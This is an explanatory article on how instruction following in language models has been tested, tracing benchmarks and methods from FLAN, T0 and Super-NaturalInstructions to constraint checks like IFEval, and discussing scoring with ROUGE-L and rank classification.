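# How instruction following in language models is measured, from unseen tasks to constraints in chat

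## What counts as following an instruction when a language model is tested?

Instruction following is a language model's ability to carry out a request written in ordinary language. Researchers test it by giving a model requests and scoring its answers, but tests under this name have differed in which requests they use and what they score. In 2021 a typical test item was an academic language exercise with a known answer, of a kind the model had not been trained on. By 2025 it was often a chat request with a rule attached, such as a word limit, and a short program checked whether the answer followed the rule.

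### From pretraining to instruction tuning

A language model predicts how a stretch of text continues, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its developers begin with pretraining, in which they run the model over an enormous collection of text and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, so that it predicts each next token better. Pretraining makes a model good at continuing the text a user gives it, called the prompt, but this can differ from following instructions. If the prompt is an exam question, for example, a plausible continuation is another exam question. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe this as a mismatch between the objective of predicting the next token on a web page and that of following a user's instructions.

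Language models were usually adapted to a new task by fine-tuning, which means further training on solved examples of that task. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that this typically required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task. They tried to do without fine-tuning in their own model, GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. In few-shot prompting, the prompt contains some solved examples (typically 10 to 100 in their experiments) followed by an unsolved one, and the model's parameters don't change. In zero-shot prompting, the prompt describes the task but contains no solved examples. *The Prompt Report* (2024), a survey of prompting techniques, reprints their illustration. The zero-shot prompt is "Translate English to French:" followed by "cheese", and the few-shot prompt adds solved pairs in between, such as "sea otter"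 with "loutre de mer".

Zero-shot prompting is a more natural test of instruction following than few-shot prompting, because solved examples show the model what the task is and it can do well without using the description. But a description alone can be vague. Brown and colleagues mention a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where even a person might not know which columns to include. Some zero-shot failures are therefore caused by how the request was written.

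GPT-3 did much worse zero-shot than few-shot on tasks such as reading comprehension. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) suspected this was partly because prompts without examples look unlike pretraining text. They fine-tuned a pretrained model on more than 60 datasets rewritten as plain-language instructions, and called the method instruction tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning prepares a model for one task, but they hoped that training on many described tasks would let the model do a new kind of task from its description.

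### Task, input and constraints

In the request "Summarize this article in three bullet points, without commas," the task is to summarize, and the article is the input. The three bullet points and the ban on commas are constraints, meaning explicit requirements on the answer beyond the task.

*On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) formalizes the common way of scoring such requests. A model M receives a core task instruction x joined with a set of constraints C = {c₁, …, cₖ}, and it has followed the instruction if its output M(x ⊕ C) satisfies every constraint in C. This test does not check whether the output accomplishes x, so the paper proposes an additional score. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 36 benchmarks in *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, also describe checking constraints as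 the typical evaluation.

Ferraz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Self-Correction with DeCRIM*, estimated that 30% of real requests to AI assistants contained constraints. If that is about right, a constraint check can't be applied to the other 70%. They also used GPT-4 to break constrained requests into task, context and constraints, and inspected 302 of the results by hand. Those 302 requests contained 1,055 constraints, about 3.5 each.

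The line between task and constraint is partly a matter of convention. In "Translate English to French", producing French is the point of the task. But *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the IFEval benchmark, lists responding in a given language as one of its 25 constraints. It also calls the constraints "instructions", which has added to the confusion over what "instruction following" means.

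A tester can score the answer to the sample request in quite different ways. To score the task, one can compare the answer with a summary that a person wrote, for instance with ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the reference answer's word sequence reappears in the model's answer. To score the constraints, a program can count the bullets and search for commas, and both of these checks are on IFEval's list. To score the user's satisfaction, one can show two answers to a person, or to a second language model acting as judge, and ask which is better. These scores easily come apart:

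| Answer to the sample request | Task | Constraints | User's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate paragraph, with commas | Pass | Fail | Depends on how much the format matters |
| Three comma-free bullets about some other article | Fail | Pass | Low |
| Three accurate comma-free bullets, each a breathless fifty words long | Pass | Pass | Doubtful |
| Four accurate, readable bullets with one stray comma | Pass | Fail | Probably high |

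An answer can satisfy a constraint and still be wrong. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. Zhou and colleagues print an answer that names John Gamgee, London and 1876, and it passes. Any other name would have passed too, because the program only counts words. In other cases the task and the constraint conflict. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice. A usable recipe will almost certainly break that rule.

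The reverse failure, where a model does the task and ignores the instruction, is harder to spot. If the instruction is "choose the correct option", a model that read it and a model that always picks the correct option get the same score. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated the two by putting every question to the model twice. One version had the normal instruction. The other told the model to choose a wrong option, report the opposite sentiment, or return double the numerical answer. They then computed an instruction-following failure rate:

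IFFR = P(ŷₙₛ = y | ŷₛ = y)

Here y is the correct answer, ŷₛ is the model's answer under the standard instruction, and ŷₙₛ is its answer under the altered one. The measure is the share of questions, among those the model can answer correctly, where the model still gives the correct answer after being told to do something else.

The test covered Qwen3.5 models ranging from 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. On multiple-choice reading questions for middle-school students, the smallest model failed to follow the instruction to answer wrongly 95.72% of the time, and the largest 4.15%. Random guessing among four options would give about 25%, so the smallest model was plainly answering the questions as usual. The problem mostly disappears in the larger models of this family, although on one set of arithmetic problems the 27-billion-parameter model failed more often than the 9-billion one. The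 results show that a model can score well on a familiar task while almost totally disregarding the instruction, but few users want wrong answers, so the rates don't indicate how often models disobey in ordinary use.

### Two early tests

In *The Turking Test*, Efrat and Levy (2020) gave a language model the kind of written guidelines that people get. The name comes from "turkers", the workers who do small paid jobs on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each prompt combined a fixed instruction with a text to apply it to. The harder tasks were ones that turkers had actually done, such as writing questions about a Wikipedia paragraph for SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset. The easiest task was to write the nth word of a sentence. They tested GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and had not been trained to follow instructions. They had applied for access to GPT-3 and were still waiting.

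They scored generously. An answer counted if it started correctly and then trailed off into nonsense. They reworded the instructions to suit the model, and for each task they reported the better of two methods of generating text. GPT-2 still did terribly:

| Job | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Write questions about a Wikipedia paragraph (SQuAD) | 0.2% |
| Write a true, a possible and a false caption from a photo's caption (SNLI) | 0.4% |
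| Write questions from a news story's highlights (NewsQA) | 4.2% |
| List all the nouns in a sentence | 9.0% |
| List the nouns that meet a condition, such as starting with a vowel | 3.5% |
| Write the nth word of a sentence | 2.0% |

A model that wrote "the" every time would have scored 6.4% on the last task. GPT-2 repeated material from the prompt in 46% of its attempts at that task, roughly as one would expect from a model built to continue text.

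The human graders gave each answer a single verdict that covered both the task and its constraints, but Efrat and Levy also examined these separately. The NewsQA guidelines forbid "why" questions and some "how" questions, and 49% of the sampled outputs contained at least one forbidden question. Efrat and Levy also applied a looser standard that accepted answers with the right form but the wrong content, meaning answers that would have been correct for some other input. In a sample of NewsQA outputs, 22% met this standard. Efrat and Levy saw prohibitions as a particular strength of instructions, since a rule can state what to avoid while solved examples can only imply it, but GPT-2 benefited little from this. Results from one weak model are limited evidence about language models in general, though, and Efrat and Levy acknowledged that a larger model, or one trained on instructional language,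 might do better.

In *Cross-Task Generalization via Natural Language Crowdsourcing Instructions*, Mishra, Khashabi and colleagues (2021) collected the guidelines behind nine existing datasets and divided them into 61 small tasks with about 193,000 solved examples. The collection, Natural Instructions, puts every guideline into the same fields, including a definition, things to avoid, points of caution, and good and bad examples. The researchers fine-tuned BART, a small model with 140 million parameters, on 49 of the tasks and tested it on the other 12.

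BART scored 13 on ROUGE-L when it was trained and tested without instructions, and 32 with them. The paper calls this a 19% gain, but the score rose by 19 points, which more than doubled it. Separate models trained directly on each task averaged 66, so there was still much room for improvement.

The 12 test tasks came from six categories, two from each. Only the verification category was absent from training, because it had just two tasks. The other five also had tasks in the training set, so a model tested on writing one sort of question had practised writing other sorts. When Mishra and colleagues removed all the question-writing tasks from training and tested on those, instructions still helped, but the scores were much lower, at 6 without instructions and 17 with them. The full instructions also contained solved examples, so the test with them was not zero-shot.

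The comparison with GPT-3 is less reliable because the result depends on whether the prompts include bad examples. Given the full instructions, BART scored 32 and GPT-3 scored 24, even though BART is more than a thousand times smaller. When the researchers removed the bad examples, BART rose to 35 and GPT-3 to 44.

Natural Instructions included constraints from the start, in a separate "things to avoid" field. Adding that field to a bare one-sentence prompt raised BART's ROUGE-L score on text-editing tasks from 34 to 58. But ROUGE-L measures resemblance to a reference answer, and there was no separate check of whether the model had obeyed the constraints. An answer could break one and still score well by sharing most of its words with the reference.

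### From academic tasks to chat prompts

The main tests and models that followed appeared in this order:

- **2021:** Wei and colleagues tested their instruction-tuned model, FLAN, on kinds of task they had kept out of its tuning. T0, the model from *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), faced a similar test.
- **March 2022:** OpenAI presented InstructGPT, and people rated its answers to prompts from the company's customers.
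- **April 2022:** Super-NaturalInstructions took the academic approach to more than 1,600 tasks. Allen Institute for AI's *Benchmarking Cross-Task Generalization* lists it as version 2 of Natural Instructions.
- **November 2022:** OpenAI released ChatGPT.
- **June 2023:** *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) compared language models' verdicts on chatbot answers with people's preferences.
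- **November 2023:** IFEval introduced its program-checked constraints.
- **July 2025:** Pyatkin and colleagues released IFBench, with 58 new constraints.

The turn from academic tasks to users' prompts began before ChatGPT. Eight months earlier, Ouyang and colleagues had argued in the InstructGPT paper that public language datasets did not reflect how their customers used the models. Work on academic tasks continued as well, with Super-NaturalInstructions coming out a month after InstructGPT.

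## How did FLAN and T0 test models on tasks they had not been trained on?

Most test tasks in the Natural Instructions experiments closely resembled training tasks, so it was unclear how new they were. Two larger projects addressed this problem in 2021. Google researchers built FLAN, and BigScience, an open research collaboration, built T0. Both teams rewrote existing datasets as instructions, fine-tuned a model on most kinds of task, and tested it on kinds they had left out of training entirely.

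### FLAN's held-out clusters

Wei and colleagues sorted 62 published datasets into 12 clusters by kind of task, such as translation, summarization or sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative). One cluster was natural language inference, in which a model reads a passage, called the premise, and decides whether another sentence, the hypothesis, is true, false or undetermined given that passage.

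A dataset counted as unseen only if training had included nothing from any cluster to which it belonged. Bosma and Wei (2021) explain in *Introducing FLAN* that practice on one question-answering dataset might help a model with another, so withholding only the test dataset could inflate its score. To test inference, the researchers tuned a pretrained model on the other clusters. To test translation, they started again from the pretrained model, put inference back in the training mixture and took translation out. They repeated this for every cluster they tested, so "FLAN" refers to a set of models trained the same way, and the published scores come from different models in that set.

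Each of these models started as LaMDA-PT, a 137-billion-parameter model that had been trained only to predict text. Tuning took much less compute than pretraining, about 60 hours on 128 processor cores. The researchers used at most 30,000 examples from any one dataset so that the large datasets would not dominate.

Sorting tasks into clusters takes judgment, as Wei and colleagues concede. Two sentences are paraphrases if each implies the other, so they also left the paraphrase cluster out of training when they tested inference, and vice versa. Some overlap remained, because the model tested on inference had trained on reading comprehension, including BoolQ, a dataset of yes/no questions about a passage. One BoolQ template puts "Can we conclude that" between the passage and the question. An inference template uses almost the same words, as the example below shows.

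### From a dataset entry to a prompt

The researchers wrote ten templates for each dataset, usually a single sentence long. Most described the dataset's original task, but up to three reversed it, for instance by asking the model to write a movie review instead of classifying one. During training, they formatted each example with one of its dataset's ten templates, chosen at random.

Here is an inference question as the model received it, divided into its parts. It comes from ANLI, a dataset of questions that people wrote with a model in the loop to make them hard for models.

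| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Premise | A short biography of the German singer Joey Heindle, who won one television show and came fifth in another, "despite universally negative reviews from the jury each week" |
| Question from the template | "Based on the paragraph above can we conclude that …?" |
| Hypothesis, which fills the blank | "Joey Heindle was highly disliked by people on television." |
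| Suffix | OPTIONS: Yes / It's impossible to say / No |
| Answer that counts as correct | Yes |

Some readers might choose "impossible to say", since a jury isn't everyone on television, but the dataset's label decides the matter.

GPT-3's developers tried to write prompts that resembled text the model could have been pretrained on. An inference prompt consisted of the premise, the hypothesis, the words "true, false, or neither?" and then "answer:", which the model was to complete. FLAN's templates read more like requests to a person, and the untuned model, LaMDA-PT, handled them badly. When Wei and colleagues asked it to translate "The dog runs." into French, it continued with "The dog runs after the cat". They therefore used GPT-3's prompts for LaMDA-PT when they compared it with FLAN. This was fair to LaMDA-PT, but the comparison therefore changes the prompt as well as the training.

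### Rank classification

If a question has a fixed list of answers, a tester can let the model write freely and see whether it produces the right one. The alternative, which Brown and colleagues had used for GPT-3, is rank classification. The tester computes how probable each permitted answer is according to the model, and treats the most probable one as the model's choice:

ĉ = argmax over c in C of Σₖ log P(cₖ | x, c₁, …, cₖ₋₁)

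Here x is the prompt, C is the set of permitted answers, and cₖ is the kth token of answer c. Summing over the tokens gives the log-probability of the whole answer.

Rank classification can give misleading results because people can say the same thing in many ways. Suppose a model gives "no" a probability of 35%, "yes" 30%, and "certainly", "correct" and "of course" 25% together. Affirmative answers have 55% of the probability, yet rank classification returns "no". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, describe the same problem with "computer" and "PC". If only one of them is on the list of options, the other still takes some of its probability. Their correction reweighs each option by how likely it already was in that kind of task, and it improved the scores of every GPT-2 and GPT-3 model they tried.

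Wei and colleagues instead dealt with the problem in the prompt. They called rank classification logically sound but imperfect, and added the OPTIONS list to show the model which wordings were acceptable. They hoped that a tuned model, like a person, would be unlikely to reply "certainly" when given the choices "Yes / It's impossible to say / No".

Rank classification has another drawback as a measure of instruction following, which is that it never lets a model give an invalid answer. A model that would have replied to a yes/no question with several paragraphs of unrelated text is still assigned a "yes" or a "no", and it may score well. In the Turking Test, GPT-2 could give invalid answers because it had to write them out.

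### What FLAN's scores showed

FLAN beat GPT-3's zero-shot scores on 20 of 25 datasets and its few-shot scores on 10. For each dataset, these counts use the template that did best on a development set, which is a set of labelled examples reserved for such choices. The researchers therefore used solved examples to pick the wording, although the model was given none.

The choice of template could matter a lot. On CB, a small inference dataset, FLAN averaged 64.1% across templates but got 83.9% with the template that did best on the development set. CB had only 56 test questions, so the gap is about 11 questions. GPT-3 had similar help, however. Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) note in *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?* that Brown and colleagues had tuned GPT-3's prompts by hand to maximise its performance.

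FLAN beat GPT-3 but was still not good at natural language inference. On SNLI, another dataset with three possible answers, it averaged 43.0%. Guessing would give 33.3%, and a model trained on the task scored 91.3%. LaMDA-PT scored 54.7% when its prompt contained a few solved examples.

Tuning also failed to help with tasks that already resembled pretraining. Wei and colleagues tested seven commonsense and coreference datasets, many of which ask for the end of an unfinished sentence or paragraph, and FLAN beat the untuned model on only three. They attribute this to the instructions being largely redundant, since a language model continues text without being told to.

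The FLAN researchers then varied the training to find out what had produced the gains. In one experiment they held out inference, commonsense reasoning and closed-book question answering (answering from memory, without a passage) and added the other clusters to training one at a time. The average score on the held-out clusters rose with each addition except sentiment analysis, and had not levelled off by the seventh. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one raised the average by almost 10%. Using more templates for each dataset made hardly any difference, which surprised the researchers, who had written ten so that the model would not get used to one wording. The results suggested collecting more kinds of task, which Super-NaturalInstructions soon did.

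The effect of instruction tuning also depended on model size. It improved performance on held-out tasks at 68 and 137 billion parameters but worsened it at 8 billion and below. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning some 40 training tasks may have used up a small model's whole capacity, while larger models had room left to learn how to follow instructions in general. They didn't test this explanation.

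The experiment most relevant to instruction following removed the instructions from training. One model was trained only on inputs and outputs, such as an English sentence followed by its French translation. Another was trained with a label naming the task and dataset, such as "[Translation: WMT'14 to French]", in place of an instruction. The scores below, all for held-out clusters, are accuracies except for translation, which uses BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation.

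| Prompts in training | Prompts in the test | Inference | Reading comprehension | Closed-book questions | Translation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Instructions | 56.2 | 77.4 | 56.6 | 30.7 | 55.2 |
| Inputs only | Instructions | 50.5 | 58.2 | 25.5 | 15.0 | 37.3 |
| Names | Instructions | 52.8 | 63.0 | 44.8 | 25.9 | 46.6 |
| Names | Names | 60.2 | 64.9 | 40.8 | 21.9 | 47.0 |

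Wei and colleagues concluded that training with instructions is crucial, and the averages support this. The drop to 37.3 overstates the effect, because that model was tested on a kind of prompt that was not in its training. The last row is a fairer comparison because the training and test prompts match, and training with instructions still raises the average by about eight points there.

On inference tasks, however, the model given dataset names did better than FLAN. Wei and colleagues attribute this largely to its score of 83.9% on CB. On the other four inference datasets, both models average about 54%. Full instructions therefore helped no more than dataset names on inference, the kind of task that featured most prominently in these papers.

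### T0 and its crowd-written prompts

T0 has 11 billion parameters, less than a tenth as many as FLAN. FLAN is a decoder-only model, which treats the prompt and its answer as one continuous text, whereas T0 is based on T5, an encoder-decoder model, in which one part processes the whole input and another writes the output. T5 learned mainly by restoring pieces of text removed from documents, a method called masked language modeling. It then trained for a shorter period on ordinary next-token prediction before the T0 team tuned it.

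The team held out four kinds of task at once and tested a single model on all of them:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, or working out what a pronoun refers to
- sentence completion, or choosing the most plausible continuation of a text
- word sense disambiguation, here deciding whether a word means the same thing in two sentences

*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* includes inference among the unseen tasks because most people find classifying pairs of sentences intuitive, even though they have never been taught to do it. The team also excluded from T0's training every dataset that Brown and colleagues had used to evaluate GPT-3.

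Sanh and colleagues separated some tasks differently from Wei and colleagues. They kept three paraphrase datasets in training, arguing that paraphrases must imply each other while inference only requires implication in one direction. They also cited evidence that training on paraphrases can lower a model's inference score. They were more worried that sentence completion might be too similar to inference, so they held out both tasks. They acknowledged that some question-answering datasets in the training mixture might contain inference or coreference problems phrased as ordinary questions, which would have been impractical to find and remove.

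To get varied prompts, the team put out an open call to researchers, and 36 people from 24 institutions contributed. The resulting collection, the Public Pool of Prompts or P3, had 2,073 prompts for 177 datasets when the paper came out. Contributors could be inventive. One prompt for recognizing duplicate questions presents the user as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether to merge two posts.

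*PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) describes the software and guidelines behind the collection. A prompt had to state the task clearly enough for an adult without special knowledge to understand. The target output had to contain only the answer, so a phrase like "The answer is" had to go in the prompt. In early experiments, prompts that listed the valid answers tended to do better, and the guidelines encouraged contributors to write some like that.

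The T0 team replaced prompts that required explicit counting or numerical indexing with versions in natural language. If a dataset recorded an answer by its position in a passage, for example, the model had to copy out the words instead. This rule was reasonable in a study of transfer between tasks, but it means that T0's scores don't measure counting. That omission matters more now, because word limits and fixed numbers of bullet points, which became standard material in IFEval, depend on counting. FLAN's developers did report that their model could not return the second word of a sentence, a version of the easiest task in the Turking Test.

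### T0's results

The T0 team used rank classification without adjusting for answer length, which puts long options at a disadvantage because each extra token multiplies the probability by a number no greater than one. They were stricter than Wei and colleagues about choosing prompts. They argued that using labelled examples to pick the best prompt leaks information about the test task, so for each dataset they ran all the P3 prompts for its original task and reported the median score. They also reported the interquartile range, the distance between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the ranked list, to show how much the wording mattered.

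T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of the 11 held-out datasets, though it was about 16 times smaller. The table gives zero-shot accuracy for some of them. FLAN's scores are averages over its templates, and the teams did not always use the same test questions, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Dataset | Guessing | GPT-3 | FLAN (mean) | T0 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CB (inference) | 33.3 | 46.4 | 64.1 | 78.6 |
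| RTE (inference) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 78.3 | 81.2 |
| ANLI, third round (inference) | 33.3 | 34.5 | 47.0 | 42.4 |
| StoryCloze (sentence completion) | 50.0 | 83.2 | 92.2 | 94.7 |
| Winogrande (coreference) | 50.0 | 70.2 | 67.3 | 60.5 |

A median can hide low scores on individual prompts. T0's mean on CB was 70.1%, more than eight points below its median, so it must have done very badly on some prompts. GPT-3 was no more consistent. The T0 team tested it on RTE with ten prompts through OpenAI's public interface. The prompt that Brown and colleagues had published scored 58.8%, below their reported 63.5%, and the other nine had a median of 53%, barely better than chance. GPT-3's figures in the table therefore somewhat overestimate how well it would do with an ordinary request.

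T0 scored lower than GPT-3 on two datasets, Winogrande and HellaSwag. HellaSwag gives the start of a description, such as a man climbing a wall with a rope, and four possible continuations. T0's median score there was 33.65%, compared with 25% for guessing. Because Wei and colleagues had suggested that instructions are redundant for such tasks, the T0 team removed them and tested again. The HellaSwag score rose to 57.93%, about the same as FLAN's. The change made little difference on Winogrande.

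T0 could pick a sensible continuation, but the instruction interfered, so the low HellaSwag score was a poor measure of that ability. The 33.65% would be more relevant for measuring how well T0 followed instructions, but neither paper uses it that way. Both aimed for accuracy on the underlying task, and an instruction was useful if it raised accuracy.

The team also trained two versions on more data. T0 was trained on 39 datasets. T0+ added datasets that Brown and colleagues had used to evaluate GPT-3, bringing the total to 49, and T0++ added most of SuperGLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, bringing it to 55. T0 scored 33.65% on HellaSwag, while T0+, which had trained on it, scored 85.79%. The difference gives an idea of how much training on a dataset can raise a model's score on it, and why it mattered to keep the test tasks out of training.

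The T0 team reported that T0++, a version of T0 trained on more datasets, beat FLAN on CB, RTE and COPA, a dataset about causes and effects. But COPA was in T0++'s training data, so only the results on CB and RTE, the two inference datasets, are wins on a held-out task.

The extra data did seem to help on inference, where T0++'s median was higher than T0's on all five datasets. The team also tested versions of T0 on 14 tasks from BIG-bench, a collection that many researchers had assembled to be difficult and unusual. On 13 of them, at least one version beat all of Google's preliminary baseline models. Some of the scores were still poor. On a set of syllogisms, for example, T0 got 51.8%, while T5 got 50.0% without the tuning.

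### Why did the two teams disagree about small models?

FLAN's training method had harmed models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, but the T0 team found that theirs helped a model with 3 billion. They suggested that masked language modeling might prepare models better for this sort of tuning, and that it might also have helped that their prompts were more diverse than FLAN's in length and creativity. They thought this diversity might also explain why the two teams got different results from adding prompts. More templates had barely helped FLAN, but when the T0 team went from one prompt per dataset to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of 11 test datasets.

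Wang and colleagues, also part of BigScience, investigated the first reason. They pretrained six combinations of architecture and objective on the same amount of text, with 4.8 billion parameters for the decoder-only models and 11 billion for the encoder-decoders, so that all six needed similar amounts of compute. Before instruction tuning, the decoder-only model trained on next-token prediction did best. After tuning on T0's data, the encoder-decoder trained by masked language modeling did best. The choice of architecture and objective, on which FLAN and T0 differed, therefore does matter. But the study tuned every model on T0's prompts, so it couldn't test whether the variety of those prompts helped. The ranking after tuning also doesn't show that tuning made the lower-ranked models worse.

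The disagreement is also smaller than it seems. The 3-billion-parameter T0 did well on StoryCloze (85%) and COPA (75%) and improved on RTE, CB and one coreference dataset, but it scored close to chance on the other six datasets.

The baselines probably account for some of the rest, although the T0 team doesn't mention this. Wei and colleagues tested their untuned model with GPT-3's prompts, which suit such models. The T0 team tested theirs with P3 prompts, on which Wang and colleagues found that untuned models do little better than chance, whatever their architecture, so tuning could hardly make the results worse. Tuning may therefore have helped T0 partly by teaching it to respond sensibly to this style of prompt at all, a benefit that the FLAN comparison mostly excluded.

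### What does a correct label show?

Both projects give strong evidence that training a model on some kinds of task improves its performance on others. They used different architectures, prompts and ways of dividing up the tasks, and both saw large gains on natural language inference without training on any inference dataset. The tasks may not have been entirely new to the models, since the T0 team suspected that pretraining data contains many examples of tasks, such as web pages of trivia questions with answers. But with the same pretraining, their model scored 51.8% on the inference dataset RTE before tuning and 81.2% after, so pretraining alone can't explain the gain.

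Both teams also looked for test questions in the pretraining text. Wei and colleagues found many overlaps, mostly in the background passages, but FLAN did not generally do better on the questions that overlapped. The T0 team found matches for 9% of HellaSwag examples but for almost none of the hypotheses in ANLI. Memorized answers are therefore unlikely to explain the main results.

Whether the models were following instructions is a separate question, on which the papers make different claims. Bosma and Wei wrote that FLAN "becomes good at following instructions in general". The T0 team said they were agnostic about why prompts help, and claimed only that prompts are a natural format for training on many tasks.

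The inference example above supports their caution. Even without the question, a passage, a candidate sentence and the options "Yes", "It's impossible to say" and "No" make it fairly clear what the user wants. A correct label shows that the model solved the problem, but neither team's accuracy scores test whether it did so because of the instruction. All 11 of T0's held-out datasets have this weakness to some degree, since the model chooses between given answers in each.

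FLAN's translation scores are better evidence of instruction following, because the same English sentence can be translated into French, German or Romanian, and only the instruction specifies which. When translation was excluded from its tuning, FLAN averaged 32.9 BLEU into French, 25.4 into German and 16.7 into Romanian. Answers in the wrong language would have scored close to zero.

Wei and colleagues also give some examples in which the input stays the same and the instruction changes. Given a sentence about John reading their paper, FLAN put it into the past tense or the passive voice on request. When told to change the verb to "eat" and the subject to Noam Chomsky, it made both changes. In another example, it was told to answer a question in Danish but translated the question into Danish instead. These are a few selected examples without a score, but they vary the instruction, which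 is the right thing to vary when testing whether a model follows instructions.

In *Evaluating Prompts Across Multiple Choice Tasks In a Zero-Shot Setting*, Orlanski (2022) tested the 3-billion-parameter T0 with prompts written for the wrong task. He ran 95 prompts on eight datasets, and a dataset's own prompts had the best median accuracy on only one of the eight. On RTE, the model scored 61.4% with RTE's own prompts, 59.6% with no prompt wording, and 73.3% with prompts written for MathQA, a set of maths problems.

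Orlanski had adapted the borrowed prompts by adding the answer choices and sometimes a few words about the real task, so they were still partly relevant. The model was also small and scored close to chance on several of the datasets. Even so, a model that relied on the description of its task probably would not score 12 points higher with a description of a different one. Other researchers wrote deliberately misleading instructions.

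## What did Super-NaturalInstructions change about the test?

In most tests of FLAN and T0, the model's answer was whichever of the listed options it assigned the highest probability. In *Super-NaturalInstructions*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022) had models write their own answers, a setup they considered more realistic. They also replaced one-sentence templates with full definitions and collected far more tasks, 1,616 in total, covering 76 task types and 55 languages.

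### The tasks and the split

Eighty-eight people contributed tasks, some of them students in a course at Arizona State University. They adapted existing datasets, reused intermediate steps from crowdsourcing projects, or invented tasks such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. Other contributors reviewed each submission, usually over four to six rounds.

Each task has a definition, some correct examples, some incorrect ones, and a set of questions with acceptable answers. The definitions had to explain the task completely, so they average 56.6 words, compared with 8.2 for FLAN's templates. In one task, the model receives two sentences and must label the second as the "cause" or "effect" of the first. In one test question, the first sentence is about a woman tolerating her friend's difficult behavior, and the second is about her knowing that the friend was going through a hard time.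 The only acceptable answer is "cause".

Some tasks also have formatting rules. In one task, the model must fill a blank with one of two names by answering "A" or "B". The incorrect example gives the right choice as "(A)", which is invalid, according to the explanation, because of the parentheses. Rank classification can't detect this kind of mistake.

Wang and colleagues held out 12 categories for testing. These contain 154 tasks, 119 in an English track and 35 in a track for other languages. Six of the categories mostly have short, fixed answers, as in natural language inference. The other six, which include writing titles and correcting grammar, mostly require free text. The researchers also removed any training task that came from the same dataset as a test task, which left 757 training tasks for the English track.

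### How ROUGE-L scores an answer

Wang and colleagues needed a single score that would work for both labels and free text. They chose ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE* (2004), had designed for comparing machine-written summaries with human ones. It uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with or without other words in between. Let LCS be the number of words in that series, m the length of the reference answer and n the length of the model's answer. Then:

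Recall: R = LCS / m

Precision: P = LCS / n

ROUGE-L: F = (1 + β²)RP / (R + β²P)

Recall is the share of the reference that the model reproduced, and precision is the share of the model's answer that matches the reference. The weight β sets how much recall counts relative to precision. If β is 1, they count equally and the formula simplifies to 2 × LCS / (m + n).

In Lin's example, the reference is "police killed the gunman". The sentence "police kill the gunman" has three of the four words in order and scores 0.75. "The gunman kill police" still scores 0.5, although it reverses who killed whom.

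The reference answer to the question about the difficult friend is "cause", so a model that answers "cause" scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1. "The second sentence is the cause" is just as correct, but it has six words, so it scores 2 × 1 / (1 + 6) = 0.29. On the usual scale of 0 to 100, a model that always answered correctly in this style would average 29, while one that chose between the two bare labels at random would average about 50.

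The wordy answer arguably deserves a penalty, since the definition specified the labels. But a low average ROUGE-L score could mean either that a model can't do the task or that it does the task in the wrong format. *Instructive Decoding* (2023), which also used ROUGE-L as its main measure of zero-shot instruction following, distinguishes between these failures, since a model may keep to the permitted labels and still choose the wrong one.

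### The scores

The table gives average ROUGE-L scores on the 119 English test tasks. Wang and colleagues made Tk-Instruct by training T5 on the 757 training tasks. The last row is an estimated ceiling, from a T5 model trained on up to 1,000 solved examples of each test task.

| Method | Parameters | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the input | – | 14.2 |
| Copy the output of a solved example | – | 28.5 |
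| T5, without instruction tuning | 11 billion | 30.2 |
| T0 | 11 billion | 32.3 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 45.0 |
| InstructGPT | 175 billion | 52.1 |
| Tk-Instruct | 11 billion | 62.0 |
| Supervised training on the test tasks | 11 billion | 74.3 |

These are not zero-shot scores. Every model received the definition and two solved examples, because that combination had worked best for Tk-Instruct.

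Tk-Instruct beat InstructGPT by almost ten points with a sixteenth of the parameters, but it had the advantage of training on hundreds of tasks with the same layout as the test tasks, written by the same group of contributors. InstructGPT may have had an advantage too, because its training data, which OpenAI had not published, could have included some of the test tasks. To save money, the researchers also tested GPT-3 and InstructGPT on only 20 questions per task, compared with up to 100 for the other models.

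T0 barely beat the untuned T5, and Wang and colleagues suspected this was because T0's training prompts had looked very different from the test's. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) found that only 64.6% of T0's answers on classification tasks were valid labels. When they forced T0 to choose a valid label, its accuracy on these tasks rose from 34.0% to 51.3%, and its overall ROUGE-L score rose from 32.3 to 40.7. T0 then beat a Tk-Instruct model under the same restriction, which got 47.1% on classification, but that model had only 770 million parameters and ten training examples per task, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full-sized Tk-Instruct. The smaller Tk-Instruct still did much better than T0 on tasks that required free text (42.2 against 27.4).

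Of T0's two overall scores, the restricted one better measures whether T0 could do the tasks. The lower one is more relevant to instruction following, because a model that is asked for "cause" or "effect" and answers with something else hasn't followed the instruction. Rank classification had hidden this weakness in T0's published results.

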